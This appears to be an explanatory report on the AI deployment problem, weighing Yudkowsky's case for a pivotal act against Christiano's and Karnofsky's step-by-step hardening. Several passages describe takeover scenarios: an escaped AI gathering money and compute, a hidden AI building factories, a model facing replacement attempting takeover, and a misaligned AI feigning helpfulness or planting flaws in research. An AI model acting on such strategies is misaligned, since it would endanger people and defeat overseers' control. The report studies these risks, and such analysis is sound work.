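# Would governments and firms use aligned AI to protect the world in time?

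## The question and the terms it needs

Much of the work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence concerns alignment, the technical problem of building an AI system that reliably does what its operators intend. The deployment problem is how somebody who has succeeded at alignment, and so has a safe and capable system, should use it to lower the risk that somebody else deploys a dangerous one. The answer depends partly on the system and partly on the governments, companies and other organisations that would have to put its work to use. People who study AI risk disagree sharply about how well those institutions would do.

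Suppose a company has trained an AI that can find flaws in software, write the repairs and design vaccines, and its operators have good reason to trust it. Several competitors, perhaps a year or two behind, are building systems of similar power with much less care.

Suppose an aligned AI finds a flaw in the software that runs the pumps at a few thousand waterworks, and writes a repair the same day. The repair protects no one until it is installed. The firm that sells the software first has to read the report, believe it, test the repair and publish an update. Each waterworks then has to hear of the update and install it, which may mean stopping the pumps for a night and paying an engineer to stand by. Some waterworks have no engineer. Others run a version so old that the seller no longer supports it, so a town council has to find the money for new equipment.

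The vaccine requires more steps. Someone has to run trials, a regulator has to judge the results, a manufacturer needs a factory and a buyer, and a health ministry has to get the doses to people who are willing to take them. The AI can also help with some of the work in both cases, by drafting trial protocols or answering the waterworks' questions. But most of what has to be decided, paid for, built and installed depends on people who don't work for the AI company and may not know about its rivals.

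### Why one aligned system does not end the danger

The company's success does not by itself stop its competitors. *Summary of “AGI Ruin”*, a digest of an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains why. The essay is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans can. Once the first AGI exists, people will be able to build more, and the later ones may not be aligned even if the first one was.

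Rivals can catch up by working out the methods themselves, hiring people who know them, or stealing the trained model. Theft would give them a powerful system without its first owner's caution. The careful company can publish its alignment methods, and probably should, but its rivals still have to use them. Suppose a safe system takes only 10 percent more effort than an unsafe one. One firm may gladly accept that, but it is much less likely that every project in every country will do so while they are all racing. The alignment methods may also stop working on the next, more capable generation of systems, so even a careful rival could fail to align its system.

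In a written debate with fellow AI researcher Richard Ngo in September 2021, Yudkowsky guessed that only a very few actors would have AGI for between three months and two years. His guess was for a good case, in which many other social difficulties had already gone away. The rivals in the example above are at the slow end of that range. Yudkowsky concluded that somebody would have to do something drastic within that time, and the next section sets out his argument.

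### The terms

An *aligned AI* is one that reliably does what its operators intend. If a hospital asks it to fix a security flaw in its network, it does so without leaving itself a hidden way back in or altering the tests to make a bad repair look good. The operators' intentions need not be good, so a government could use an aligned AI to spy on its citizens.

The *deployment problem* is the question of how to use safe AI to lower the risk that someone else deploys dangerous AI. One instance is the company's choice about its flaw-finder. If it releases the tool to everyone now, defenders can start repairs, but attackers can look for the same flaws. If it holds the tool back, the flaws stay unfixed while rivals catch up.

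*Hardening the world* means taking many measures that each make the world harder to harm. Examples include the repaired pumps, a laboratory that checks sewage for new pathogens, and a rule that large AI projects must report what they are training. Nobody expects any one of these to be enough. Ordinary commercial use of aligned AI may also help, since a dangerous system would have to compete with safe ones of similar power for money and allies.

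In this report, a *pivotal act* is a single large action, done with a powerful AI, that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky's stock example in the debate with Ngo is to build microscopic machines that copy themselves in the open air and melt every GPU, the type of chip used to train AI. He uses this as a placeholder to show roughly how much power such an act would need and how far outside normal politics it would be, and says he has no plan to do it. Some writers use the term more broadly, for any event that decisively improves humanity's prospects. This would include copying fifty researchers into computers and running them ten thousand times faster, even though that wouldn't stop anyone from building a world-destroying AI.

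Both uses are deliberately strict. A measure that raises the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 51 percent is well worth having but is not pivotal. Almost every hardening measure has a similarly modest effect on its own. Much of the dispute is over whether enough of them could together make the world safe, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that they might.

*Civilizational adequacy* is the degree to which a society's institutions find and carry out the available measures against a serious problem in time. For example, a cheap treatment that would help millions of people might go unused because nobody runs the studies to prove it, which would bring researchers few citations and funders little prestige. That society is inadequate at this task even if everyone involved is good at their job.

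The phrase "at that task" matters because adequacy is relative to a goal and a price. For example, part of a society is adequate at saving ten thousand lives for $100,000 if there is no obvious unused way to do so. The deployment problem adds a deadline, so a vaccine programme that would not have worked until a year after the dangerous AI appeared counts as a failure.

### Three claims that people run together

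Pessimism about institutions tends to arrive as a single thought, but it contains three claims:

- Governments and firms handle many serious problems badly.
- They would fail to put aligned AI to protective use in the time available.
- A developer with aligned AI should therefore act decisively without them.

Institutions could perform badly in general and still use aligned AI to protect the world in time. A country can take fifteen years to approve a railway and still ground a faulty type of aircraft within days. A bank whose directors have never thought about AI risk will still repair its payment system, because theft costs it money. Capable AI also changes what measures cost, and institutions that rejected a measure at one price may well accept it at a hundredth of that price. Equally, an agency that does its ordinary work well could fail badly at a new, fast-moving task against a threat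 nobody has yet seen. General competence is some evidence about how institutions would do here, but their record on similar tasks should count for much more.

Even if governments and firms would fail to protect the world in time, it does not follow that a developer should act alone. Acting alone would be justified only if some action would work, the developer could carry it out safely, and attempting it would do less damage than not attempting it. A government could also take decisive action by shutting down dangerous projects on its own territory, or several governments could agree to do so together.

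Andrew Critch's essay *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) makes a related distinction between a result that secures the world and the way people reach it. Many institutions acting together might bring about such a result without any one of them performing a pivotal act. Critch admits that this would require solving many coordination problems, and he doesn't predict that humanity will solve them. He argues for trying because the attempt would make relations between AI labs and militaries safer than one lab's plan to do everything itself would. Someone who finds both routes hopeless can also conclude that the outlook is bad without endorsing either.

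The debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky shows how easily the question about institutions gets set aside. Ngo suspected that they disagreed about geopolitics, and that this affected which actions each of them thought would be big enough. They did not pursue this, because Ngo thought both of them had more to contribute on how minds work. That was reasonable given their limited time, but it means they barely argued about whether governments and firms would fail at this particular task.

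### What hardening consists of and who controls it

*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Otto and SammyDMartin, 2025) asks whether defensive AI that follows its operators' intentions could hold off a hostile AI capable of taking over. It considers two forms of attack. In one, the hostile AI gradually infiltrates many systems after its release, then launches a coordinated attack everywhere. In the other, it attacks suddenly, before any release, through existing weaknesses. A defence still awaiting funding is useless against the sudden attack. The proposed defences cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, physical infrastructure, AI safety and policy.

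Official bodies have drawn up overlapping lists of measures, usually under the name of societal resilience. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, calls for stronger critical infrastructure, tools to detect AI-generated content and institutions that can respond to novel threats, according to a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD). Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a July statement of international research priorities, has a chapter on societal resilience that includes monitoring the AI ecosystem and responding to incidents. Together, the lists cover roughly five kinds of measure.

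| Kind of measure | Examples | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Finding and repairing flaws; replacing systems too old to repair | Sellers and volunteer maintainers, who write the updates; every organisation that runs the software, which decides whether to install them |
| Biology | Watching for new pathogens; faster vaccines; checks on orders for synthetic DNA | Health ministries, drug regulators, manufacturers and DNA suppliers; individuals, who accept or refuse a vaccine |
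| Physical infrastructure | Manual backups for power and water; cleaner indoor air | Utilities and building owners; the regulators and councils that approve the spending |
| AI monitoring | Tracking who is training powerful systems; spotting AIs that misbehave after release | AI developers, chip makers and data-centre owners, who hold the information; governments, which can demand it at home but must bargain for it or apply pressure abroad |
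| Public understanding | Demonstrations of dangerous behaviour; labels on AI-generated content | Developers and researchers, who have the evidence; media, online platforms and schools, which pass it on |

The developer in the example appears directly in only two of these rows. It controls its product, the price and what evidence it publishes. It could get furthest with little help in software, since it could give the repair tool away and send finished repairs to whoever maintains the code. Someone else would still have to install the repairs at each waterworks.

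Protective measures differ in how many people must agree to them. A fairly small number of companies train the most powerful models or make the chips for them, so a few decisions could bring much of the field under monitoring, though some of those decisions belong to rival governments. Cleaner indoor air needs the consent of a very large number of building owners, and no single owner's consent makes much difference. To improve public understanding, a developer can, without asking anyone, publish a frightening demonstration of what a system can do. But the developer cannot make people believe the demonstration, which may also spur careless rivals to build such a system.

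Permission belongs on the list with money and labour. Otto and SammyDMartin point out that the people and companies who control a defensive AI have to obey the law, so the AI is effectively bound by it too. If a company's AI detects a rogue system running on a stranger's server, shutting that system down may well count as breaking in, unless the owner consents or some authority has the power to order it. A defender with better technology could therefore still have to wait for permission.

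### What the question takes for granted

The discussion assumes that at least one project has an aligned AI. This is a very large assumption, and many researchers think building one is the harder half of the problem. The assumption lets us focus on the other half, which is whether the world would be safe even if the technical work succeeded.

The question does not assume that anyone outside the project can tell whether the AI is aligned. A dangerous AI might behave well in tests, so a waterworks manager who receives a repair written by an AI can't easily know whether that AI is safe. Some of the hesitation that looks like institutional failure to people inside the AI company would be ordinary prudence for the manager.

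This report treats the speed of AI progress as an input and doesn't try to settle it. Faster progress probably brings the careless rivals closer, though it may also give the defenders better tools. If the first dangerous AI is expected three months after the first strong defensive one, the question is whether institutions can do in that time what normally takes them years. The question is much easier if the expected gap is five years. Evidence about health ministries or software updates can help show which defences could be in place after a given amount of time, but it can't show which forecast is right.

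## The case that institutions would act too late

Yudkowsky has argued for most of the pessimistic case, though in separate places and over several years. Steve Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, supplied the part about why well-behaved AIs might fail to stop dangerous ones. Combined, their arguments give four premises and a conclusion:

1. Governments, firms and professions often leave good remedies unused for years, even when the remedies are cheap and would save many lives.
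2. Once one developer can build an AI capable of destroying the world, others will be able to do so within months or a few years, and their number will keep growing.
3. No use of AI that is weak enough to be safe is also strong enough to stop those others.
4. Aligned AIs in ordinary use won't stop them either, because attack is easier than defence and because people will withhold the trust, money or legal authority that the defending AIs need.
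5. So if governments and firms respond in their usual way, one of the later developers will destroy the world before the protections are ready. Only a drastic act with a powerful aligned AI could prevent this.

Someone who thinks highly of governments could still accept much of this argument, because its claims about later developers and weak uses of AI mostly concern chips, algorithms and engineering. The behavior of institutions matters to the claims about unused remedies and about the trust, money and authority that a defending AI would need.

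### Good remedies go unused

Yudkowsky, in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), asks when an individual can expect to know or do better than the experts. His answer depends on distinguishing three properties that people often confuse. A price is efficient if nobody could know that it is too high or too low. Microsoft's share price comes close. A market is inexploitable if nobody can profit from knowing that its prices are wrong. For example, someone who is sure that a city's houses are overpriced has no practical way to bet against them. The third property is adequacy, in the sense defined earlier. The test of saving ten thousand lives for $100,000 comes from Yudkowsky, who applies it to medicine.

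The book's first chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, explains why share prices are hard to beat. Thousands of clever people look for mistakes in them, these people soon learn whether they were right, and no committee can stop them from trading. Anyone who finds a mistake makes money by trading on it, which moves the price towards the right level.

Without those conditions, a mistake can last. Yudkowsky thought that the Bank of Japan was creating far too little money in the years before 2013, at a cost of trillions of dollars in lost output. Investors who knew this could not profit from it, because share prices already reflected it. Only the bank's governors could change the policy, and they were not paid more if the economy improved. Protection against dangerous AI has a similar problem, because a firm that stopped a rival's AI from killing everyone could not charge the people it saved.

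Yudkowsky sorts the causes of such failures into three groups. In one, the people making a decision have nothing to gain from getting it right, or nothing to lose from getting it wrong. A regulator who approves a harmful product may lose their career, but when people die waiting for a good one, their families rarely know whom to blame.

Sometimes a person who knows something cannot convince the person who decides. The standard example in economics is the used car. A seller may know that a car is sound, but would say so even if it weren't, so a buyer who would pay $10,000 for a sound car offers only $8,000. Some honest sellers then leave the market, which gives buyers even more reason for suspicion. A developer with an aligned AI would be in the honest seller's position. A careless rival would make the same claim, and a minister may have no way to test which claim is true.

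Yudkowsky puts most weight on bad equilibria. In a Nash equilibrium, no party can gain by changing its behavior alone. For example, buyers and sellers may all use a poor classified-ads site because the other side is there. They would all be better off on a better site, and would stay there if they moved together, but the first to move would find nobody to trade with. AI developers may be in a worse position. Five companies might all prefer that all five slow down, but each would still gain by cheating once the others had slowed, so they would need somebody to enforce an agreement as well as somebody to arrange it.

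The book's central example is an intravenous fluid for feeding babies whose digestion does not work. In the United States, the usual fluid got its fat from soybean oil, and many of the babies developed liver disease. A European product called Omegaven used fish oil instead. Yudkowsky quotes a comparison of babies who had liver damage. Of the 49 who stayed on soybean oil, 12 died and 6 needed a liver transplant. Of the 42 who received fish oil, 3 died and 1 needed a transplant. American hospitals still went on using soybean oil for years.

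The psychiatrist Scott Alexander had published a harsh version of this story that blamed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator. He then checked it and reported what he found in *Details Of The Infant Fish Oil Story*, which relies mainly on a speech by Kathleen Gura, the pharmacist who did most to get the fluid approved. In 2002 Gura needed a fluid for a child with a soy allergy at Boston Children's Hospital, and the FDA let the hospital import Omegaven within 48 hours. Colleagues then tried the leftovers on mice, which did not get liver disease. Gura's team wrote almost twenty grant proposals to follow this up, but outside funders rejected them, saying everyone knew the fat was not the cause of the disease.

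In 2004 the hospital gave the fluid to a dying baby, who recovered. A small randomised trial, which the FDA helped to fund, then found that it cut deaths to about a quarter. The research stalled because doctors elsewhere wanted more evidence than one small trial, but the Boston team thought the results were already strong enough that it would be unethical to run a larger trial in which some babies went without the fluid. The manufacturer, Fresenius, expected little profit from treating a rare disease and did not apply for approval until 2012. The FDA approved the product in 2018.

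Kevin Drum, a political blogger, used the same speech to dispute Alexander's original account. In *A 3-part story about short bowel syndrome and the FDA*, Drum points out that the regulator took six years, not sixteen, because nobody had applied before 2012. The regulator also improved the application and accepted weaker evidence than usual. Drum adds that by 2012 many hospitals were already using the fluid on an emergency basis, which conflicts with the book's statement that only one could provide it. Alexander replied in *Contra Drum On The Fish Oil Story* that the problem was known beyond a few Boston specialists, since NBC had reported on the unapproved treatment in 2013. Alexander also holds that the real fault is that the requirements for approval are so demanding that they deter manufacturers and funders, however helpful the agency's staff may be.

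The corrected story fits Yudkowsky's theory better than the one about a foolish regulator did. The manufacturer had little to gain, the people with the knowledge could not pass it on, and no one could easily run the trial that would have settled the matter. The corrected story also makes the failure look less obvious. A Cochrane review of the medical evidence found only one weak study showing the benefit, so a doctor who hesitated in 2007 was not ignoring a known cure. Some of the certainty that everyone should have acted comes from hindsight.

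The Bank of Japan example has held up less well. Yudkowsky wrote that Japan's economy had been shrinking, and that it grew by 2.3 percent immediately after the bank began creating much more money in 2013. Matthew Barnett checked this against official figures in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* (2023). Apart from the drop in the global recession, output had not been trending down before 2013, and Barnett saw no clear change in the trend afterwards. Inflation also stayed mostly below the bank's 2 percent target until 2022. Barnett doesn't conclude that creating more money was wrong, and some of Yudkowsky's defenders reply that the bank never created enough to test the advice. But the episode no longer shows an outsider correctly spotting an error worth trillions. That matters for the pessimist about AI, who is also an outsider predicting that officials will get something wrong.

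Yudkowsky openly calls the Japanese example cherry-picked. More generally, a collection of failures can show how institutions get stuck, but not how often. The book also mentions a success. The death rate under anaesthesia stayed roughly constant for more than two decades, then fell to less than a hundredth of that level, helped by monitoring standards that the profession adopted in the 1980s. Anaesthetists had a strong reason to follow the standards because patients often sued them. The same theory explains both this success and the babies' deaths, and it predicts that institutions will perform better where decision-makers bear the consequences of their mistakes.

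On that reasoning, the fact that an AI catastrophe would kill the decision-makers too should make them only a little more willing to prevent it. One official's decision to fund a defence changes the chance of catastrophe only slightly, but it hurts that official's budget or career immediately. The incentive is stronger when the threat is also to something the decision-maker owns, such as a bank's payment system. So the book gives good reason to expect trouble with defences that protect everyone a little, and weaker reason to expect it with defences that protect the buyer.

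Yudkowsky also does not think that seeing that a system is broken is enough to outperform it. *Living in an Inadequate World*, a later chapter, describes people who took on such problems and failed, after assuming they could succeed just by doing better on the one thing they cared about. A developer that watches a health ministry fail has not learned that it could do the ministry's job, and whether it may act alone is a separate question.

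### Other developers follow soon

In his 2022 essay on AGI ruin, Yudkowsky argues that the time to act is limited because chips suitable for training AI are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He estimates that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If the strongest developers all agree to hold back, weaker ones will eventually reach the same point. Holding back therefore only extends the time limit, unless progress in both hardware and software stops completely worldwide.

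Suppose, for example, that a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips to train this year, and better algorithms cut that number to a third every year. Training it would take about 11,000 chips after two years and about 1,200 after four. A handful of companies and governments might be able to afford 100,000 chips, but thousands of organisations could afford 1,200, including some that treaty negotiators don't know about. If a defence depends on persuading every developer, the number to persuade grows each year, and a single refusal can be enough to undo it.

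The direction of this argument is more convincing than its dates. The essay gives no calculation for the two years, and the range of three months to two years in the debate with Ngo was also a guess. How fast the followers arrive depends partly on things people can influence, such as who can buy chips, how well companies guard their trained models, and what researchers publish. Yudkowsky accepts that restraint by powerful developers gains time, but objects that it achieves nothing else. But two more years would be very useful to a health ministry or software company that needs four years to finish a job.

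The premise is also partly political, because governments can influence who gets chips. If they tracked large purchases and agreed to inspect the biggest data centres, fewer developers could follow, at least until dangerous systems needed so little computing power that small clusters were enough. A pessimist can reply that governments won't do this, but then the short deadline rests partly on a low opinion of governments and can't be independent evidence for that opinion.

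### No weak use of AI is enough

Yudkowsky next argues that the first developer has to use its system to do something large enough to change what its rivals can do, which is why he calls for a pivotal act. The developer could instead build only weak AIs, which could not do great harm even if something went wrong. He compares this to building a sponge, which is perfectly safe but doesn't prevent another laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

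Could a weak AI perform one? Yudkowsky says no, and the reasoning goes roughly like this:

- Stopping every other dangerous project in the world takes a great deal of power, since the people running those projects don't want anyone to stop them and are about as capable as the people trying.
- If abilities near the human level were enough, humans could do it now without waiting for AI. Nobody has found a way.
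- The AI must therefore work out and carry out things that people cannot. A system that can do that could also kill everyone, so it is safe only if its alignment holds.

He adds that nobody has managed to name a weak act that would work, and that there is no reason one should exist. A chatbot that made scientifically literate arguments on social media might improve public debate, but it would not stop a laboratory that ignored the debate.

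Yudkowsky deliberately chose "burn all GPUs", the placeholder described earlier, as a mild overestimate of what a developer would have to do. If burning the chips were the least drastic act that worked, it would be the one to choose, and he could no longer say that he doesn't advocate it. It would be a poor choice anyway, because the tiny machines would have to find chips all over a complicated world without harming anything else, and getting every detail right would make alignment needlessly hard. He told Ngo that he had another act in mind that would be easier to align, but he didn't name it because it was also far outside what was politically acceptable.

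Yudkowsky also uses the example to test alignment proposals. He asks how a proposed method would help align a system strong enough to shut down all the GPUs in the world. He says the method often works only for a system too weak to do that.

In their debate, Ngo and Yudkowsky considered the gentler option of having AI make progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky thought this more dangerous than having AI engineer tiny machines, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. Ngo also asked about an AI that only proved theorems. Yudkowsky did not rule out building one safely and said he would be extremely interested if proofs alone could save the world, but he knew of no theorem whose proof would do that.

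The weak step in the argument is inferring that a task takes superhuman ability because nobody has done it. People leave many things undone because they cost too much or because somebody refuses. A million AI engineers, each no better than a competent human, could rewrite old software that no government could afford to have people rewrite. Closing dangerous AI projects takes willing governments, not superhuman ability, at least while the projects need large and visible data centres. AI might make governments more willing by making inspections cheap or producing convincing evidence of the danger.

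Yudkowsky could answer that all this still leaves some developer free to carry on, and that answer has force if the standard is stopping everyone. But a commenter on the essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* points out that people use "pivotal act" to mean either gaining permanent control of the world or preventing any other AGI from gaining such control for the foreseeable future, which might be much easier. Christiano objects to the demand for one decisive act, and would have aligned AIs do a wide range of ordinary protective work.

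The claim that no weak AI would be enough rests partly on technology and partly on politics. It is strongest if one developer has to act against the wishes of all the others. If governments consent, many measures become possible without a dangerously powerful AI, and the argument then depends on the earlier pessimism about governments.

### Well-behaved AIs fail to protect the world

Suppose aligned AIs spread through companies, armies and public services, and their owners use them to defend themselves, but nobody attempts anything drastic. Byrnes gives several reasons why dangerous AIs could still win.

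First, attack may be easier than defence. A defender of a country's food supply has to protect farms, warehouses, ports and shops, while an attacker can choose a single crop disease. Otto and SammyDMartin argue similarly that if an attacker can take over by winning in any one area of defence, success in the others doesn't help. If there are five such areas, and each defence has an independent 95 percent chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is about 77 percent.

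But the same arithmetic can favour the defender. If one attack has to get past three separate safeguards, and each fails 30 percent of the time, the attack succeeds less than 3 percent of the time. Otto and SammyDMartin recommend layering safeguards in this way, like slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. An intelligent attacker will look for places where the holes line up, so the true figure would probably be higher. Otto and SammyDMartin conclude that the balance between attack and defence remains uncertain even if alignment is solved. That conclusion isn't reassuring, but it supports the pessimistic premise less than its proponents need.

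Byrnes's next concern is that the people in charge of an aligned AI may not know that it is aligned, or may know and still refuse to let it act quickly on its own. Suppose an AI detects an intrusion into a power grid and wants to disconnect half the network. If it needs approval from a manager, who must first consult a lawyer, the attack may be over before anyone decides. But letting it act without approval gives it the power to cause a blackout. The grid company's reluctance is sensible, especially when a dangerous AI would make an identical request. A company can reduce the delay by agreeing in advance which actions the AI may take, and by letting it take reversible ones first. This would help more with familiar attacks than with new ones.

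Law and custom add to the delay, as the example of the rogue system on a stranger's server showed. But a government can pass emergency powers, and an attacker that breaks the law openly gives it a reason to do so. This delay therefore matters most against a secret or very fast attack. It may matter much less in a conflict that lasts for months, when soldiers and police can do many things that would be illegal in peacetime.

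Byrnes also thinks that defenders may lack the resources, and that some dangerous AIs have to be stopped before anyone builds them because no defence would work afterwards. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes how defence might fail even if every AI obeys its owner. As more people acquire AIs that can improve themselves, somebody eventually tells one to hide, improve itself and take over. The essay argues that better network security would not help, because the AI could build factories out of reach, underground if necessary, and develop new weapons there. Solving alignment would not prevent this takeover, because it is ordered by a person whose AI is already aligned.

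In the story, the hidden AI has a long time to work undisturbed. But factories need power, materials and machine parts, and a society with many capable AIs of its own would be better able to notice where those go. Earlier attempts by weaker AIs might also reveal the danger. Otto and SammyDMartin observe that an AI expecting its developer to shut it down might gamble on a small chance of success, and that another might overestimate its abilities. They quote the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that a model facing replacement within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance of success. If such an attempt failed, people might respond before a stronger system arrived.

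Pessimists doubt that people would respond well, and often cite gain-of-function research (experiments that can make viruses more dangerous) after covid-19. This doubt is about institutions rather than about attack being easier than defence. One of the few routes Byrnes considers feasible is building a massive defence system after an AGI-related catastrophe. The others are preventing all AGIs by force, or letting friendly AGIs that no longer accept human correction fight the dangerous ones. He thinks each of these is unlikely, partly because responsible people would hesitate to use AI so aggressively and partly because mistakes could themselves be disastrous.

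### If institutions were merely slow

Some institutions are slow but will eventually act on their own. Others are stuck until somebody changes their incentives or rules, and for years the two kinds can look the same. Yudkowsky's theory is mainly about stuck institutions, but the ones in his main examples all eventually changed. The FDA approved the fish-oil fluid. Many American hospitals adopted hand-washing and similar precautions against infections from tubes placed in large veins, and these infections fell by 43 percent after only partial adoption. The Bank of Japan changed its policy under pressure from a new prime minister. Some of these changes took unusual effort from outside, so the examples don't show that waiting is enough, but they are better evidence of long delays than of permanent failure.

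Long delays alone may be enough to support the pessimistic argument. The fish-oil fluid took fourteen years to go from the first baby it saved to full approval, and Yudkowsky's upper guess for the gap between developers is two years. An institution that eventually did everything right could still miss such a deadline by more than a decade. The argument would then be easier to defend, because it wouldn't depend on officials being stupid or corrupt.

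What would help depends on whether institutions are slow or stuck. If they are slow, they can finish more of the work by starting earlier or by having more time before the followers arrive. For example, a government could order vaccine factories before anyone has a dangerous pathogen, or agree in advance how it will test software repairs written by AI. If institutions are stuck, the extra years may be wasted, because nobody has a reason to use them. Somebody would first have to pay the manufacturer, change who is liable, or get the developers to make an enforceable agreement.

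The fish-oil case also shows how much speed depends on the regulatory route. The regulator let one hospital treat one child within 48 hours but took six years to approve the product for general sale. Most of the remaining delay came before anyone applied for that approval. A defence that can use the emergency route might meet a two-year deadline, but one that first needs a funder, an applicant and a large trial probably would not.

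In some versions of the argument, the speed of institutions makes no difference. If a single hidden AI can defeat every defence that people could build, even the most efficient government would lose unless it had stopped the AI from being built. If attackers need years to assemble their weapons while defenders can repair most weaknesses in months, even slow institutions could act in time. The quality of governments and firms matters most between these extremes, where good defences are possible but take about as long to put in place as the followers take to arrive.

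## The case for strengthening the world step by step

Paul Christiano also has little faith in governments, but he thinks humanity could still survive by using aligned AI in many modest ways. His *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) responds to Yudkowsky's essay on AGI ruin and begins with a long list of points on which the two agree.

Christiano sees a good chance that powerful AI systems would deliberately and permanently take power away from humans, perhaps abruptly. He doubts people will agree about the danger before it is serious, and he thinks the world might well respond in a totally unproductive way even if they did. In 2019 he gave humanity an even chance of responding well to a new problem with very high stakes, and he lowered that estimate because of covid. He adds that not building powerful AI would take a kind of cooperation between countries that has often failed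 when the stakes were clearer and the temptation to cheat was smaller.

In the discussion that followed, Christiano nonetheless put the risk of losing control to misaligned AI nearer to 20 percent than to 99.99 percent. He and Yudkowsky disagree partly about alignment, which Christiano thinks researchers can study by trial and error before a mistake becomes fatal. The rest of their disagreement is about what aligned AI could do for a badly run world.

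### Why Christiano rejects the pivotal act

Christiano calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided, partly because he expects weaker AIs to come first. Developers train AIs to do impressive things, so training tends to weed out systems that hide their abilities. Before anyone has an AI that can build chip-destroying machines, there should be AIs that can do slightly less impressive engineering. By then, those weaker AIs will either have caused a disaster in a more ordinary way or have sped up human research enormously. A developer who could melt the world's chips would therefore already be in a world full of capable AIs.

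Christiano's other reason concerns the odds of success. Suppose the aim is to restrict who can buy powerful computers. On Yudkowsky's route, one laboratory first gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to impose its will on everyone else. That power would also let it dictate anything else it liked, and states would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. Gaining it would also require an AI so strong that Yudkowsky himself thinks it would probably kill everyone. Christiano accepts that persuading governments to restrict computers would be a historically unusual success, but he still thinks it more likely than Yudkowsky thinks survival is. To someone who puts survival at 1 percent, for example, a political campaign with a 5 percent chance of success should look more promising than it otherwise would.

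That doesn't make a 5 percent chance comforting, and it doesn't establish the true figure. Christiano says that someone who knew much more than he does about how government works might be justified in dismissing the political route, but he doesn't think Yudkowsky has that knowledge.

### Three ways to lower the risk

In place of a single act, Christiano names three things that aligned AIs could do. None of them has to be decisive.

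Aligned AIs could speed up alignment research. For example, a thousand copies of an aligned AI might train small models with hidden goals, test whether a detection method finds those goals, fix the method where it fails, and start again the next day. If the improved method is cheap and the developer publishes it, even a careless rival may adopt it, just to avoid embarrassing failures. Christiano expects AI to start helping slightly with such work well before it can double the pace of AI research. By the time it can double that pace, he thinks it should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly.

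The same AIs would also speed up the work of making AI more powerful, and that work is easier to score. A laboratory can measure whether a new model writes better code, but it has no equally good measure of whether the model is honest. Much therefore depends on whether people can check an AI's alignment research. Christiano says that in almost every field, checking a result is much easier than producing it. A well-known counterexample is Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map, which mathematicians accepted for eleven years before one of them found the flaw. A dishonest AI could plant such a flaw on purpose, and people outside the project may be unable to tell its research from an aligned AI's.

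Aligned AIs could also produce convincing demonstrations of danger. Suppose researchers catch a model misbehaving, train it until it seems perfectly behaved, then examine its internal workings and find that it still checks every situation for a chance to misbehave unseen. If other laboratories could reproduce that finding, it would probably persuade a minister more than any argument about what future systems might do. Finding it could take an enormous amount of tedious analysis, which AIs could do.

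Christiano concedes that people who agree about a danger may still respond uselessly, which counts against this route. Some developers would also see the demonstration as evidence of how capable the model is, and hurry to build a similar one. But persuading the few governments that control the supply of advanced chips could be enough, and governments did react strongly to covid, though late.

The third route is to use up what Christiano calls "free energy". The phrase comes from Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria*, where it means an opportunity for gain that nobody has taken yet, such as an underpriced share. An AI that escaped from its developer would begin with very little and need such opportunities to grow. It might look for paid work, badly secured computers to take over, or a way to outmatch the police. Christiano wants aligned AIs to remove these opportunities first by doing the work,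 securing the computers, and improving the technology of armies and law enforcement.

Suppose an escaped AI pays $1 an hour for the computing power to run each copy of itself, and each copy earns $20 an hour writing software. One hour's work then pays for twenty hours of running copies, so the AI can multiply very fast. But if aligned AIs already sell the same work for $1.05 an hour, each of the escaped AI's copies makes only five cents' profit an hour and must work twenty hours to pay for one extra hour of computing. The escaped AI can still grow, but slowly, and it has to win its customers from established sellers.

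There are three good objections to this route:

- An intelligent attacker looks for the weakest point. If defenders close 90 of 100 security holes, the attacker uses one of the other ten, so each bit of real protection takes a great deal of work.
- Ordinary rivalry prepares people for the wrong threats. Countries spy on one another and so have reason to pay for computer security. None of them wants to release a plague that would kill its own citizens too, so their rivalry does much less to produce defences against one.
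- An efficient economy can be a fragile one. A factory that keeps no spare parts earns more in a normal year and stops sooner in a crisis.

The rivalry objection is the most serious. As Yudkowsky's theory of institutions predicts, people use up free energy when they can profit from it, but nobody gets rich by making a city slightly harder to infect. Christiano's third route should therefore work better against an AI that needs money and computers than against one that needs only a pathogen.

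### Success without dignity

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a broader version of the case in a 2023 post called "Success without dignity". The title plays on Yudkowsky's "death with dignity", the idea that humanity is probably doomed but should at least put up a good fight. Karnofsky imagined a poor effort, with hardly any more people working on AI risk than in 2023 and no surprising discoveries, and still gave humanity more than a 10 percent chance of avoiding an AI takeover.

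In Karnofsky's scenario, developers first build AIs of roughly human ability that are safe enough to use. He thinks this could be easy or extremely hard. If it is easy and cheap, most developers will do it, and aligned systems will greatly outnumber misaligned ones. That leaves the deployment problem, which he divides into stopping the misaligned systems of similar ability and keeping AIs aligned as they become far more capable than people.

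He describes three events that could then change the balance:

1. Researchers, with a great deal of help from AIs, find an alignment method that is cheap and keeps working on much more capable systems, and most developers adopt it.
2. Somebody demonstrates the danger decisively, and AIs help to run a campaign that persuades policymakers to set standards and monitor AI projects.
3. Something else shifts the odds. For example, AIs might become so good at finding and repairing security holes that defenders gain the upper hand, and people can contain even very capable systems.

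After any of these, misaligned AIs would be rare compared with aligned ones. The aligned majority could use its numbers to press for stricter standards and better monitoring, which would make misaligned AIs rarer still.

Karnofsky himself has described what could prevent the second event. A misaligned AI's best strategy may be to stay helpful and honest for years while people give it control of their code, companies and eventually armies. Nobody would then have any bad behaviour to demonstrate. Researchers might find suspicious signs inside the model, but he thinks those signs alone would be unlikely to convince many people.

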